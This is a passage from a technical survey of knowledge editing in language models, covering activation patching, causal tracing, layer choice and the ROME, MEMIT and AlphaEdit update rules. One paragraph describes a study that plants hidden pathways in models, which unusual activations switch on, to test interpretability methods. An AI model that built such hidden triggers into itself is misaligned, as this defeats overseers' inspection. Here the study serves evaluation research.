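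One risk is that later layers also use the direction the edit writes for another behaviour. Another is that the edit changes how much later tokens copy from the edited token, because attention heads in these layers set that amount by comparing a query with the token's vector.

The closest thing to a failing case comes from experiments on activations. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one text and replaces a vector, or its component along one direction, with the value from another text. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the direction so that this replacement produces a chosen answer. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) tested both on film reviews, such as "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", which the model had to sum up as "great" or "terrible". They measured each effect as a share of the change in the answer's log odds from replacing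 the whole review. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, replacing the entire vector at the verb after layer 10 had 9% of the full effect, while replacing only its component along the trained direction had 86%.

Editing only the trained direction had a larger effect than replacing the whole vector, mainly because it made later layers attend more to the verb, which replacing the whole vector did not do. When Tanyel and Ayvaz froze attention at its original values, nearly all of the difference disappeared.

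Across 78 tasks and six small models, the trained direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. Freezing attention removed 58% of the total excess but only about 10% of the effect of replacing whole vectors. Most of the excess also disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the whole vector's effect instead of to maximize its own.

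ROME and similar editors also train the vector they write until the model gives the new answer. Such a vector could work by making later tokens attend more to the edited token, which would affect everything they copy from it, including unrelated facts. The experiments measured only the intended answer, so they do not show how often this causes harm.

### Whether the model uses the feature

A change along a direction can alter an answer even if the model never uses that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and explain it with a network that copies its input x to its output y:

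h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries the signal to the output, because the output does not depend on h₁ and h₂ is always zero. If we run the network on 1 and patch in the component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run on 5, the hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had replaced the signal. But the difference between the two runs came from h₁, and the patch wrote half of it into h₂, which does affect the output. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone would not have changed the output.

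In GPT-2 small, W maps an MLP's 3,072 neurons to 768 outputs, so activations can change along at least three quarters of the dimensions without changing the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues tested the model on texts such as one in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands something to someone. The text stops just before the recipient's name, which should be "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads signal which name comes first, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless trained a direction in this MLP to make the model prefer the wrong name, and another in the residual stream just after it.

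| What the patch replaced | Reduction in the correct name's lead | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that W maps to zero | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The lead is the difference between the two names' logits (the scores from which the model computes probabilities), and a reduction above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average. The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the part that W maps to zero, and replacing the whole MLP activation had no such effect. The stream direction passed similar tests. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so such directions are unlikely to reflect something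 the model learned.

The finding applies to weight edits too. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL, ROME's edits closely resembled changes along a single activation direction, and these changes almost entirely failed without the part that W maps to zero. A rank-one edit can therefore succeed in a layer that does not store the fact, so its success doesn't show where the fact is stored. Makelov and colleagues don't count this against the edit, because its purpose is to change the model. But it may still be a problem for locality, because if the edit adds a new route and leaves the old one in place, some questions could still get the old answer.

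### The dispute over the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They object that natural activations also vary along directions that W maps to zero, so a genuine feature can have a component along those directions. Their example is h₃, the direction that really carries the signal in the small network. Without the part of h₃ that the output weights map to zero, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction.

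This counterexample depends on how the remaining part of the direction is scaled. Wu and colleagues leave it at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the subspace it spans, which amounts to rescaling it to length one, and the output is then the full 5. But the misleading direction also gives 5 under this rule, because the network's only output depends on a single direction. The toy network is too small for the test to separate good directions from bad ones.

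The reply also criticises the experiments. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, on a task where the model is right 91.6% of the time, and the lead can shrink by half without any answer changing. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this point. Several components contribute to the answer, so one that removes nearly half of the lead matters, and three like it would flip the answer. The criticism of their experiment with facts is harder to dismiss. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may not generalise to others.

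Both sides accept that a patch can combine directions in ways that ordinary text does not. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows how easily this happens. If natural vectors fill a disc of radius one, both (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) lie inside it, but taking the larger coordinate from each gives (0.9, 0.9), which lies outside. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) argues that its own subspaces are less at risk. It chooses them to share as little information as possible rather than to maximise the effect of a patch, so values from different texts should combine more naturally.

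Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models to find out how often interventions succeed through the wrong mechanism. The pathways did nothing on the benchmark prompts, but an unusual activation could switch them on. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of DAS's successes went through planted pathways that visibly pushed neurons outside their normal range. Measuring how far the patched vector lay from natural ones did not expose these cases, and two such distance measures did worse than chance on this task.

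A test further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen held every later MLP neuron within the range it has on natural text with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. In unmodified models, this test flagged at most 0.8% of successful interventions of the standard kinds. That is reassuring, but the test also caught at most 2.6% of the wrong-mechanism successes when a planted pathway kept each neuron within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

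### Steering a behaviour and explaining it

In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) test features at the values they have on ordinary text. They studied a sparse-autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 2B that responds to people, films and other entities the model doesn't know. With strong steering along this feature, the model declined to answer 79% of questions about unknown entities, up from 33%. Setting the feature to a high but natural value at the entity's last token raised the 33% rate by only 1.5 points, which is within the margin of error. A much higher value at the same token added 12 points. So part of the weak result comes from editing only one token, but the feature had a clear effect only outside its natural range.

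The main tests use pairs of prompts, such as questions about a known and an unknown film. *Installation* copies the feature's value from the prompt that shows the behaviour into the one that doesn't. *Removal* copies it the other way. *Rescue* disrupts both the feature and the behaviour with an edit in an earlier layer, then restores only the feature. Installation and removal scores are shares of the natural difference between the prompts, and rescue is the share of the disruption that restoring the feature reverses.

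| What they tested | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 features for subject–verb agreement, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Single unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not tested |

The single feature fails because there is little evidence that the model relies on it, even though it steers the behaviour strongly. The set of agreement features passes all three tests.

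The relevant test depends on the edit. An editor could probably make Llama decline more questions by installing its known–unknown direction, since doing so reproduced 89% of the difference. Deleting the same direction at that token would do almost nothing to make the model decline less.

The results also depend on how the researcher writes the value into the model. A second method matched the requested values of the agreement features much more exactly, but installation fell to 0.80 and rescue to 0.56. Later layers read the residual stream, and the two methods change it differently. Che and Li note that copying a natural value into another prompt can create an overall vector that no text produces, so a high score does not prove the mechanism.

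### Redundant mechanisms and self-repair

Editing one component can have less effect than expected, even if the model uses the feature being edited. Other components may already carry the same information, or a later component may take over when an earlier one fails, which researchers call self-repair. Makelov and colleagues mention backup heads in GPT-2 that act somewhat like the heads that normally copy the correct name. Che and Li cite earlier experiments in which later components compensated for disabled attention heads and layers, and suggest that this could explain the weak effect of removal in Llama.

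In their experiment on refusals, an edit at only one location would have left most of the behaviour in place. They fitted a direction that separates instructions the model refuses from those it answers. Moving the activation to its typical value for refused prompts, at one token in one layer, raised refusals by 29 points. Moving it the other way at the same place lowered refusals by only 6 points, while removing the direction at every layer and token lowered them by 45.

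The gap between 6 and 45 points could mean that the model has backups, or that refusal is a single computation spread over many tokens and layers. Comparing the effects of removing and restoring a component can help to distinguish these cases. If several components carry the same information, removing one changes little, while restoring one after an upstream disruption brings back much of the behaviour. If the model needs several components together, removing one does a lot of damage and restoring one has little effect.

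Wu and colleagues found a case of the second kind in GPT-2 when they looked for the signal that encodes which name came first. In layer 8, no trained direction within a single attention head could change the model's answer. The two most important heads together changed less than 20% of answers. The full effect required nearly all the heads, so an edit to one head probably couldn't install this signal.

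If changing one component has little effect because of redundancy, editors may be tempted to increase δ, which raises the leakage in proportion, or to edit more places, which makes the change more likely to affect other behaviour.

### What an editor can check beforehand

Stored activations are enough to check the read direction. The other checks require running the model with altered activations, but not changing its weights.

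| Condition | Check before editing | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Selective read direction | Compute the leakage for keys from many protected prompts, including close neighbours, and look at the largest values as well as the average | Text outside the sample |
| Later layers use the written vector as intended | Add δ at the target token, with attention free and then frozen, and test other questions about the same subject; clamp later neurons to their natural range | Unusual combinations of neurons that each stay in range |
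| The model uses the feature | Install, remove and rescue it at natural values; compare its effect with that of replacing the whole vector | Effects at other tokens, or with another way of writing the value |
| No second mechanism | Compare removal at one place with removal everywhere, and removal with rescue | Backups that the chosen prompts do not activate |

Replacing the whole vector is a useful first step because it needs no training and only a few runs per prompt pair. If replacing the whole vector at a location has no effect but editing along the planned direction does, the researcher has found a way to control the answer there, but has no evidence that the model normally produces the answer that way. This comparison can also mislead, because the effects of two real features can cancel out when the researcher replaces both.

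Checking later use is the hardest of the four because the written vector passes through every remaining layer, and each may process it differently depending on the text. Trial runs can reveal a harmful use but cannot rule one out for untested prompts.

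## Choosing which layers to edit

The conditions for a local edit can hold in one layer and fail in another, so an editor has to choose a layer before choosing directions within it. These are the usual ways to do so:

| Way to choose | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the layer that others used | None | The best layer differs between models |
| Causal tracing | One run per token and layer, for every prompt | Locates the old answer, not the best place to write a new one |
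| Gradient score | Two backward passes per prompt, covering all layers | A rough guide that can favour success over locality |
| Trial edits | One edit per candidate layer and test case | Slow, and the winner depends on the score |
| A separate choice for each fact | A trained selector, or a new search every time | Little to gain if one layer suits most facts |

Editors who work with sparse features can also pick the layer whose features are most specific to the target concept.

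Copying a layer range from one model to another is risky, even when the models are similar in size. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) tried MEMIT on every run of four consecutive layers in several models. Layers 1 to 4 worked best in LLaMA-3-8B, and layers 7 to 10 worked best in Qwen2.5-7B.

### How causal tracing works

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing together with ROME to find out which activations a model needs to recall a fact. Their example is the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The method compares three kinds of run:

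1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher stores all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens. The model loses much of the information about which building the prompt mentions, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, the researcher adds the same noise but puts back the clean activation at one token in one layer, then lets the later layers run as usual. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carried information the answer depends on.

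The researcher repeats the third run for every token and layer. The effect of each restoration can be expressed as a share of the lost probability:

share recovered = (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run for a similar prompt in GPT-J. If restoring one activation raised the corrupted run's probability to 0.40, it would recover 43% of the difference.

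Meng and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL. Adding noise to the subject's token embeddings lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, the most for any layer at that token. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention outputs. This is why ROME edits an MLP in a middle layer and takes its key from the subject's last token.

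Tracing is slow because, as *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) notes, each prompt needs one restored run for every token at every layer. A ten-token prompt in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL needs 480 runs. However, the editor has to do the tracing only once per model.

The results also locate the information less exactly than a single peak implies. The residual stream in layer 15 contains everything that earlier layers added, so a large effect there does not show that layer 15's own weights supplied the information. Restoring the MLP output of one layer usually changes little, so researchers restore a window of five or ten layers at once, which makes the location less precise.

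The peak for an individual prompt can also depend on its wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with a third prompt. Further training can also move the peak. In *Moir* (2026), the average peak for a Qwen3 model shifted from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning.

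### Does tracing show where to edit?

If a fact is stored in a particular layer, that layer seems the natural place to change it. Hase and colleagues tested this assumption on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already knew. They traced each fact, then used ROME to replace its answer in separate edits at nine layers between the first and the last (28th). For each edit, they computed a rewrite score, the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase, and compared it with the fact's tracing effect in the same layer.

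The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, so edits worked slightly worse for facts with a stronger tracing effect at that layer. It was close to zero in most other layers. Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%.

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Most of the 94.7% therefore probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the rest. Scores this close to the maximum left little variation for tracing to predict.

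This ceiling probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the finding also held for scores on paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, for GPT2-XL, for ZsRE and for another way of locating facts. Hase and colleagues also tried three more editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident of it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 points. Tracing helped most on the task most similar to it, which trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

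Hase and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that an edit in one layer can override information from others, since every layer adds to the same residual stream. They summarise this as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any middle MLP could store any fact. But Hase and colleagues see a problem with the first explanation. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so it should matter where information enters the stream.

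Their second explanation is that tracing shows which activations carry a fact, while editing requires knowing which weights can most effectively change it. Park and Jo found support for this in two masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. Tracing agreed closely with two other ways of locating facts, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98, so it was probably measuring something real. But its correlation with the success of edits across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA and only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked well over a much wider range of layers than the trace suggested.

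Tracing is still useful for choosing which token to edit. In three further diffusion models, edits worked best at the subject's last token, as the original traces of GPT-2 XL would suggest. In LLaDA-1.5, one of the three, 95% of edits succeeded there, compared with 68% at the subject's first token and 41% just after the subject. Traces averaged over facts can also help identify a reasonable range of layers. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that layers with stronger average effects gave better edits. This is compatible with the GPT-J results, which mainly concern whether a fact's own trace predicts where that fact is easiest to change.

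### Where the old and new answers part

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion*, identify a more basic mismatch between what tracing measures and what an edit is meant to do. Suppose a model completes "World Cup's winner is" with "France" and the editor wants "Argentina". Tracing measures what restores "France", but it cannot do the same for "Argentina" because that answer had a low probability to begin with.

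They therefore compared the two answers directly. At each layer, they applied the model's final output matrix to the current vector, as if the model stopped there, and recorded how highly each answer ranked among all tokens. Over 10,000 prompts in LLaMA-7B, they found three stages:

- In the low layers, at the subject's last token, the old answer rose in rank while the new one rose only slightly.
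- In the middle layers, at the position where the model makes its prediction, both rose. They suggest that attention retrieves every answer that fits the relation.
- Early in the high layers, at the same position, the old answer became more probable while the new one fell in rank.

The JEEP method edits both low and high layers because the answers behave differently in the first and third stages. It optimises the two changes together so that they do not conflict. The table shows the results of 10,000 simultaneous edits to LLaMA-7B on a version of CounterFact. The score is the harmonic mean of success on the edited prompts, success on paraphrases, and locality.

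| Layers edited | Score |
|---|---|
| High only | 66.3 |
| Low only | 84.1 |
| Both, optimised separately | 83.3 |
| Both, optimised together | 85.9 |

Editing the low layers, as earlier methods already did, accounts for nearly all of the performance. Adding the high layers gains 1.8 points, and only with joint optimisation. The comparison of answers gives a plausible reason to edit the high layers, but a layer that responds differently to two answers is not necessarily a good one to edit. Like tracing, the comparison can suggest which layers to try editing.

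### One layer for nearly every query

If a fact's own trace is a poor guide to the best layer, an alternative is to edit every fact at the same layer. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) argue that some fixed layers, which they call golden layers, perform almost as well on average as editing each query at its own best layer. To look for them, they ran R-ROME, a variant of ROME, at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B on five datasets.

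On ZsRE, CounterFact and WikiRecent, the best fixed layer came within 2.4 percentage points of the per-query best in every model. The gap was larger on WikiBio, a dataset of biographical statements, reaching 7.6 points in Gemma3 (85.4% against 93.0%). The difference was not statistically significant in six of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. That count understates the support for the claim, because the per-query best is chosen in hindsight, which no practical method can do. But the results measure success on the edited prompt with teacher forcing, which is an easy test.

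The best layer also depends on the score. These are the best fixed layers on ZsRE:

| Model | Edited prompt | Paraphrase | Portability | Locality | Average of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 19 | 17 | 29 | 47 | 16 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 10 | 6 | 12 | 3 | 7 |
| Gemma3-12B | 18 | 40 | 22 | 11 | 19 |

Layer 47 is the last in GPT-2 XL. It may score best for locality simply because an edit there has little effect.

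To find a golden layer without trial edits, Datta and colleagues propose layer gradient analysis (LGA). For each query in a small sample, they compute the model's loss on the old answer and on the new one. The loss is low when the model considers an answer likely, and its gradient records how much each weight affects it. Let g be the part of the old answer's gradient that belongs to layer L, and g′ the same part of the new answer's gradient. The layer's score is

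score(L) = sum over queries of g · g′

They edit the layer with the highest score, after excluding layers whose scores are outliers.

They justify the score by arguing that a high score guarantees a small edit. To first order, the smallest weight change that lowers the new answer's loss by δ has length δ/‖g′‖. Since g · g′ is at most ‖g‖‖g′‖, a high score means g′ must be long, so the change can be short. They expect a shorter change to preserve more unrelated knowledge.

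This argument does not explain why the score should include g. Suppose layer A has g = (3, 1) and g′ = (2, 2), while layer B has g = (4, 0) and g′ = (0, 4). A scores 8 and B scores 0, but B needs the shorter change, δ/4 compared with δ/2.83 for A. The change in A would also lower the old answer's loss by δ, making the answer the editor wants to replace more likely, while the change in B would not affect that loss.

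The case for LGA therefore rests on its results, shown here for ZsRE. The random rows are averages over three layers.

| Model | Layer chosen by | Edited prompt | Paraphrase | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Random | 85.4% | 59.2% | 97.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | Tracing | 96.7% | 74.7% | 96.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | LGA | 98.5% | 81.5% | 95.4% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Random | 95.8% | 81.2% | 98.9% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Tracing | 95.9% | 88.6% | 99.2% |
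| LLaMA2-7B | LGA | 96.3% | 89.9% | 99.3% |
| Gemma3-12B | Random | 82.0% | 76.9% | 79.9% |
| Gemma3-12B | Tracing | 85.8% | 70.4% | 94.2% |
| Gemma3-12B | LGA | 95.4% | 88.0% | 77.4% |

LGA gave the most successful edits in all three models, although in LLaMA2 even random layers did almost as well on the edited prompt. In Gemma3, locality was 17 points lower with LGA than with tracing. Someone who cares mostly about side effects would prefer the traced layer there, even though LGA has the higher average over all scores.

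LGA's largest relative gain over tracing on the edited prompt was 19.2%, from 68.2% to 81.2%, for Gemma3 on WikiBio. SaLEM, an older method that uses only the new answer's gradient, reached 81.5% in the same test. A layer chosen by trial edits on about 30 held-out cases reached 85%.

A variant of LGA that uses only the length of g′ matched the full score exactly on WikiBio in LLaMA2 and Gemma3. In GPT-2 XL, it did much worse (40.6% against 74.8%), so the old answer's gradient sometimes helps. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026) proposes another layer score based on the new answer alone.

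LGA's clearer advantage is speed. For GPT-2 XL, it was about 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer, while tracing was sometimes no faster than trying them all, particularly on the long WikiBio prompts.

Other researchers choose layers separately for each fact. In *HiEdit* (2026), a selector trained by reinforcement learning outperformed random layer choice in Llama-3-8B. In a sample of 32 facts, it tended to choose layers 20 and 24 for music and layers 14 and 15 for diseases. But a good fixed layer would be harder to beat than random ones. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared choosing layers for each input with always using the traced layers, in a Gemma3 model that also processes images. Choosing layers for each input raised reliability from 95.2% to 96.0% but lowered generalisation from 93.3% to 91.1%.

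### Spreading an edit over several layers

A single layer has limited room for new associations, which is one reason MEMIT spreads its edits over several. It first computes the intended shift at the last of these layers, then edits each layer to supply an equal share of the shift that remains. *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (2025) compared these shares with shifts computed separately for each layer. The two differed more in layers further from the last one, and edits that used the shares failed more often. *DOW-KE* (2026) also found that the combined change falls short of the intended shift.

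A better reason to edit several layers would be that different layers store different parts of the target. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested for this with 200 rules from mathematics and physics. Each rule has three forms. For the geometric mean, an edit replaces the formula √(ab) with √(a+b), the description with "the square root of the sum", and the worked instance for 16 and 9 with √(16+9) = 5.

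They traced the three forms separately. In GPT-J, formulas and descriptions peaked in layers 2 to 4 and instances in layers 13 to 15. The pattern was similar in two Qwen models (3 to 5 and 12 to 14) and in LLaMA-3-8B (7 to 9 and 15 to 16). Their method, DMLE, therefore makes one shared update for formulas and descriptions in the early layers and a separate one for instances in the middle layers.

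Wang and colleagues scored rule understanding, which requires consistency across all three forms, and instance portability, which tests whether the model can apply the new rule to numbers.

| Model | Rule understanding, MEMIT | Rule understanding, DMLE | Instance portability, MEMIT | Instance portability, DMLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 11.3% | 84.9% | 23.1% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.3% | 85.5% | 36.5% | 63.5% |
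| Qwen2-7B | 19.6% | 87.6% | 39.9% | 64.6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 12.4% | 45.9% | 26.6% | 41.2% |

Most of the improvement in rule understanding probably comes from editing all three forms of a rule together, rather than from the choice of layers. In these comparisons, DMLE edited all three forms, whereas MEMIT edited each form independently and its scores are averages over those edits. When Wang and colleagues edited all three forms in one fixed range of layers in Qwen2-7B, rule understanding was already 82.5%. Moving the instance updates to the middle layers raised it only to 84.9%, but raised instance portability from 50.6% to 63.9%. In LLaMA-3-8B, the same change raised portability from 35.5% to 40.4%. In that model, DMLE succeeded on only 54% of the edited prompts, compared with 95% when the new rule was put in the prompt instead.

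So editing at different depths seems to help a model apply an edited rule to numbers, which is some evidence that tracing can be useful for knowledge with several forms. The evidence is not conclusive, because DMLE also edits two groups of layers while the fixed version edits one. A control that swapped the groups, editing formulas in the middle layers and instances in the early ones, would show whether the traced depths matter.

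### A procedure for choosing

Trial edits are the most direct test, and cheap methods can limit how many an editor needs. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) follows this approach for Gemma-2-2B. It uses tracing to propose layers 3 to 10, then compares eight candidate ranges by editing the same 1,000 facts in each. A similar procedure for other edits would be:

1. Shortlist a few layers or short ranges. Include the usual default for the model, the layers with the highest gradient scores and, if there is time, the peak of a trace averaged over many facts. If the target has several forms, such as a formula and its instances, make a shortlist for each.
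2. Edit held-out cases at each candidate, starting from the original weights every time and making as many edits at once as the final edit will. Datta and colleagues used about a tenth of each dataset, or 30 to 120 cases where they give the number. For the edited prompt, the layer they chose this way came within 1.6 points of the best one in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, and 4.4 points below it in the other.
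3. Set a minimum success rate on edited prompts and paraphrases, then choose the candidate with the fewest side effects among those that reach it. Park and Jo instead ranked layers only by success and generalisation, because the most local edits tended to be too weak. A minimum success rate rules out weak edits without ignoring locality.
4. Run the same trials at random layers, with the same tuning. Three are too few in a model with 48 layers, because one draw from the last few can lower the average considerably. If the shortlisted layers do no better than ten or so random ones, the method behind the shortlist has added nothing.
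5. Fix the layer and measure the final edit on new cases.

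## Editing facts inside a chosen subspace of a layer

In an edit ΔW = uvᵀ to the chosen layer, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit limit side effects mainly through the read direction v. This protects facts about other subjects, whose keys differ from the target's. But two facts about the same subject have nearly the same key, so no choice of v can change only one of them. That requires restricting the written vector u. SUIT restricts both vectors, and DiKE concentrates on u.

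### The least-squares edit behind ROME and MEMIT

Let the columns of K₀ be keys whose outputs should stay the same. Adding ΔW to the weights changes these outputs by ΔW K₀. Both methods are designed to keep ‖ΔW K₀‖², the sum of the squared entries of that change, small, but they treat the new facts differently.

For ROME, let k be the target's key and δ the shift that the layer's output needs. Among all edits with ΔW k = δ exactly, ROME picks the one with the smallest ‖ΔW K₀‖²:

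ΔW = δ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k), where C = K₀K₀ᵀ

For MEMIT, put the keys of all the new facts in K₁, the outputs they should have in V₁, and the missing shifts in R = V₁ − WK₁. MEMIT minimises the sum of two errors:

‖(W + ΔW)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔW K₀‖²

(It also puts a weight on the second error, omitted here.) At the minimum, the derivative with respect to ΔW is zero:

(ΔW K₁ − R)K₁ᵀ + ΔW K₀K₀ᵀ = 0

Solving for ΔW gives

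ΔW = R K₁ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

For a single fact, MEMIT's edit is ROME's edit multiplied by a/(1 + a), where a = kᵀC⁻¹k. Both edits therefore depend on the input only through its component along C⁻¹k, but MEMIT produces only part of the intended shift δ. If the target's key lies along directions that old keys rarely use, a is large and MEMIT produces nearly all of δ. If the key resembles many old keys, a is small and MEMIT produces much less of it.

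Both methods compute δ beforehand by adding a trial vector at the subject's last token and adjusting it by gradient descent until the model gives the new answer. One penalty keeps this vector short, and another limits how much it changes the model's prediction after a prompt such as "Chrome is a".

### How AlphaEdit protects old keys

In MEMIT, the two errors compete, so a better fit to the new facts can mean more damage to the old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEdit*, try to remove the competition by confining the edit to directions in which the protected keys have almost no component. Their method has four steps:

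1. Collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of K₀.
2. Decompose K₀K₀ᵀ into perpendicular directions (eigenvectors), each with an eigenvalue. The eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of all protected keys along that direction.
3. Discard every direction with an eigenvalue above 10⁻². Put the remaining ones in a matrix Û and compute the projector P = ÛÛᵀ, which removes everything outside them from a vector.
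4. Look for an edit of the form ΔP, a free matrix Δ multiplied by P.

If the eigenvalues of the kept directions were exactly zero, PK₀ would be zero as well, and (W + ΔP)K₀ would equal WK₀ for every Δ. The objective would then need no term for the protected keys. AlphaEdit minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔP Kₚ‖²

The second term keeps the edit small, and the third limits damage to earlier edits, whose keys are in Kₚ. Setting the derivative to zero gives

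ΔP = R K₁ᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

The projector doesn't depend on the new facts, so the editor computes it once per layer and reuses it. Fang and colleagues say that adding the projector to MEMIT takes a single line of code.

### What projection costs

Take a target key k = (1, 0, 0), a protected key q = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and an unprotected input x = (0, 1, 0). The plain edit δkᵀ reads along k. To protect q, subtract from k its component along q:

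Pk = k − (k·q)q = (1, 0, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.64, −0.48, 0)

This vector is perpendicular to q, but its inner product with k is only 0.64. Dividing it by 0.64 restores the full effect on k and gives the read direction (1, −0.75, 0).

| Input | Shift from the plain edit | Shift from the projected edit |
|---|---|---|
| Target k | δ | δ |
| Protected q | 0.6δ | 0 |
| Unprotected x | 0 | −0.75δ |

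The projected edit is 1.25 times larger than the plain one, and it affects an input that the plain edit does not. In general, if k and q are unit vectors at an angle θ, Pk has length sin θ and the rescaled read direction has length 1/sin θ. This length is 2 at 30° and 5.8 at 10°.

With many protected keys, θ is the angle between k and the space they span. If the editor protects both q and x, these keys span the plane that contains k, so Pk is zero and no edit is possible.

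AlphaEdit doesn't rescale all the way, because its objective penalises large edits. For a single fact with no earlier edits, its formula reduces to

ΔP = δ(Pk)ᵀ / (1 + ‖Pk‖²)

and delivers the share ‖Pk‖²/(1 + ‖Pk‖²) of the shift. In the example, that is 0.64/1.64, or 39%. If both keys were ten times longer, it would be 64/65, or 98%. So when a target is close to the protected keys, AlphaEdit tends to make a weak edit instead of a very large one.

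### Why the guarantee is only approximate

Fang and colleagues prove that the edit leaves the outputs for protected keys unchanged, but the proof assumes eigenvalues of exactly zero. In practice, eigenvalues are rarely zero, which is why the method needs a cutoff. With a cutoff of 10⁻², the definition of P implies

‖ΔP K₀‖² ≤ 0.01 ‖ΔP‖²

This is a strong limit if K₀K₀ᵀ is a sum over 100,000 keys, as in the formula. If the software divides the matrix by the number of keys, the same cutoff limits only the average change per key, and the total can be 100,000 times larger. The cutoff also depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling the length of every key quadruples the eigenvalues, so the same cutoff can protect many directions in one layer and few in another.

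The protection also covers only the keys in the sample, so text that the sample doesn't represent is like x in the example. Earlier edits are less protected than the Wikipedia keys because the method preserves them through a penalty, which the new facts can outweigh.

Editing several layers can weaken this protection further. AlphaEdit changes five layers in Llama-3-8B, and each layer's projector protects keys taken from the original model. If a small error in the first edited layer changes the residual stream for a protected text, the text's key in the next layer will differ slightly from the one in K₀, so the projector may not fully protect it.

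### AlphaEdit's original results

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The table shows their CounterFact results as of 2025. The scores compare the probabilities of the old and new answers.

| Model | Method | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | No edit | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |
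| GPT-J | No edit | 16.2% | 18.6% | 83.1% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.6% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
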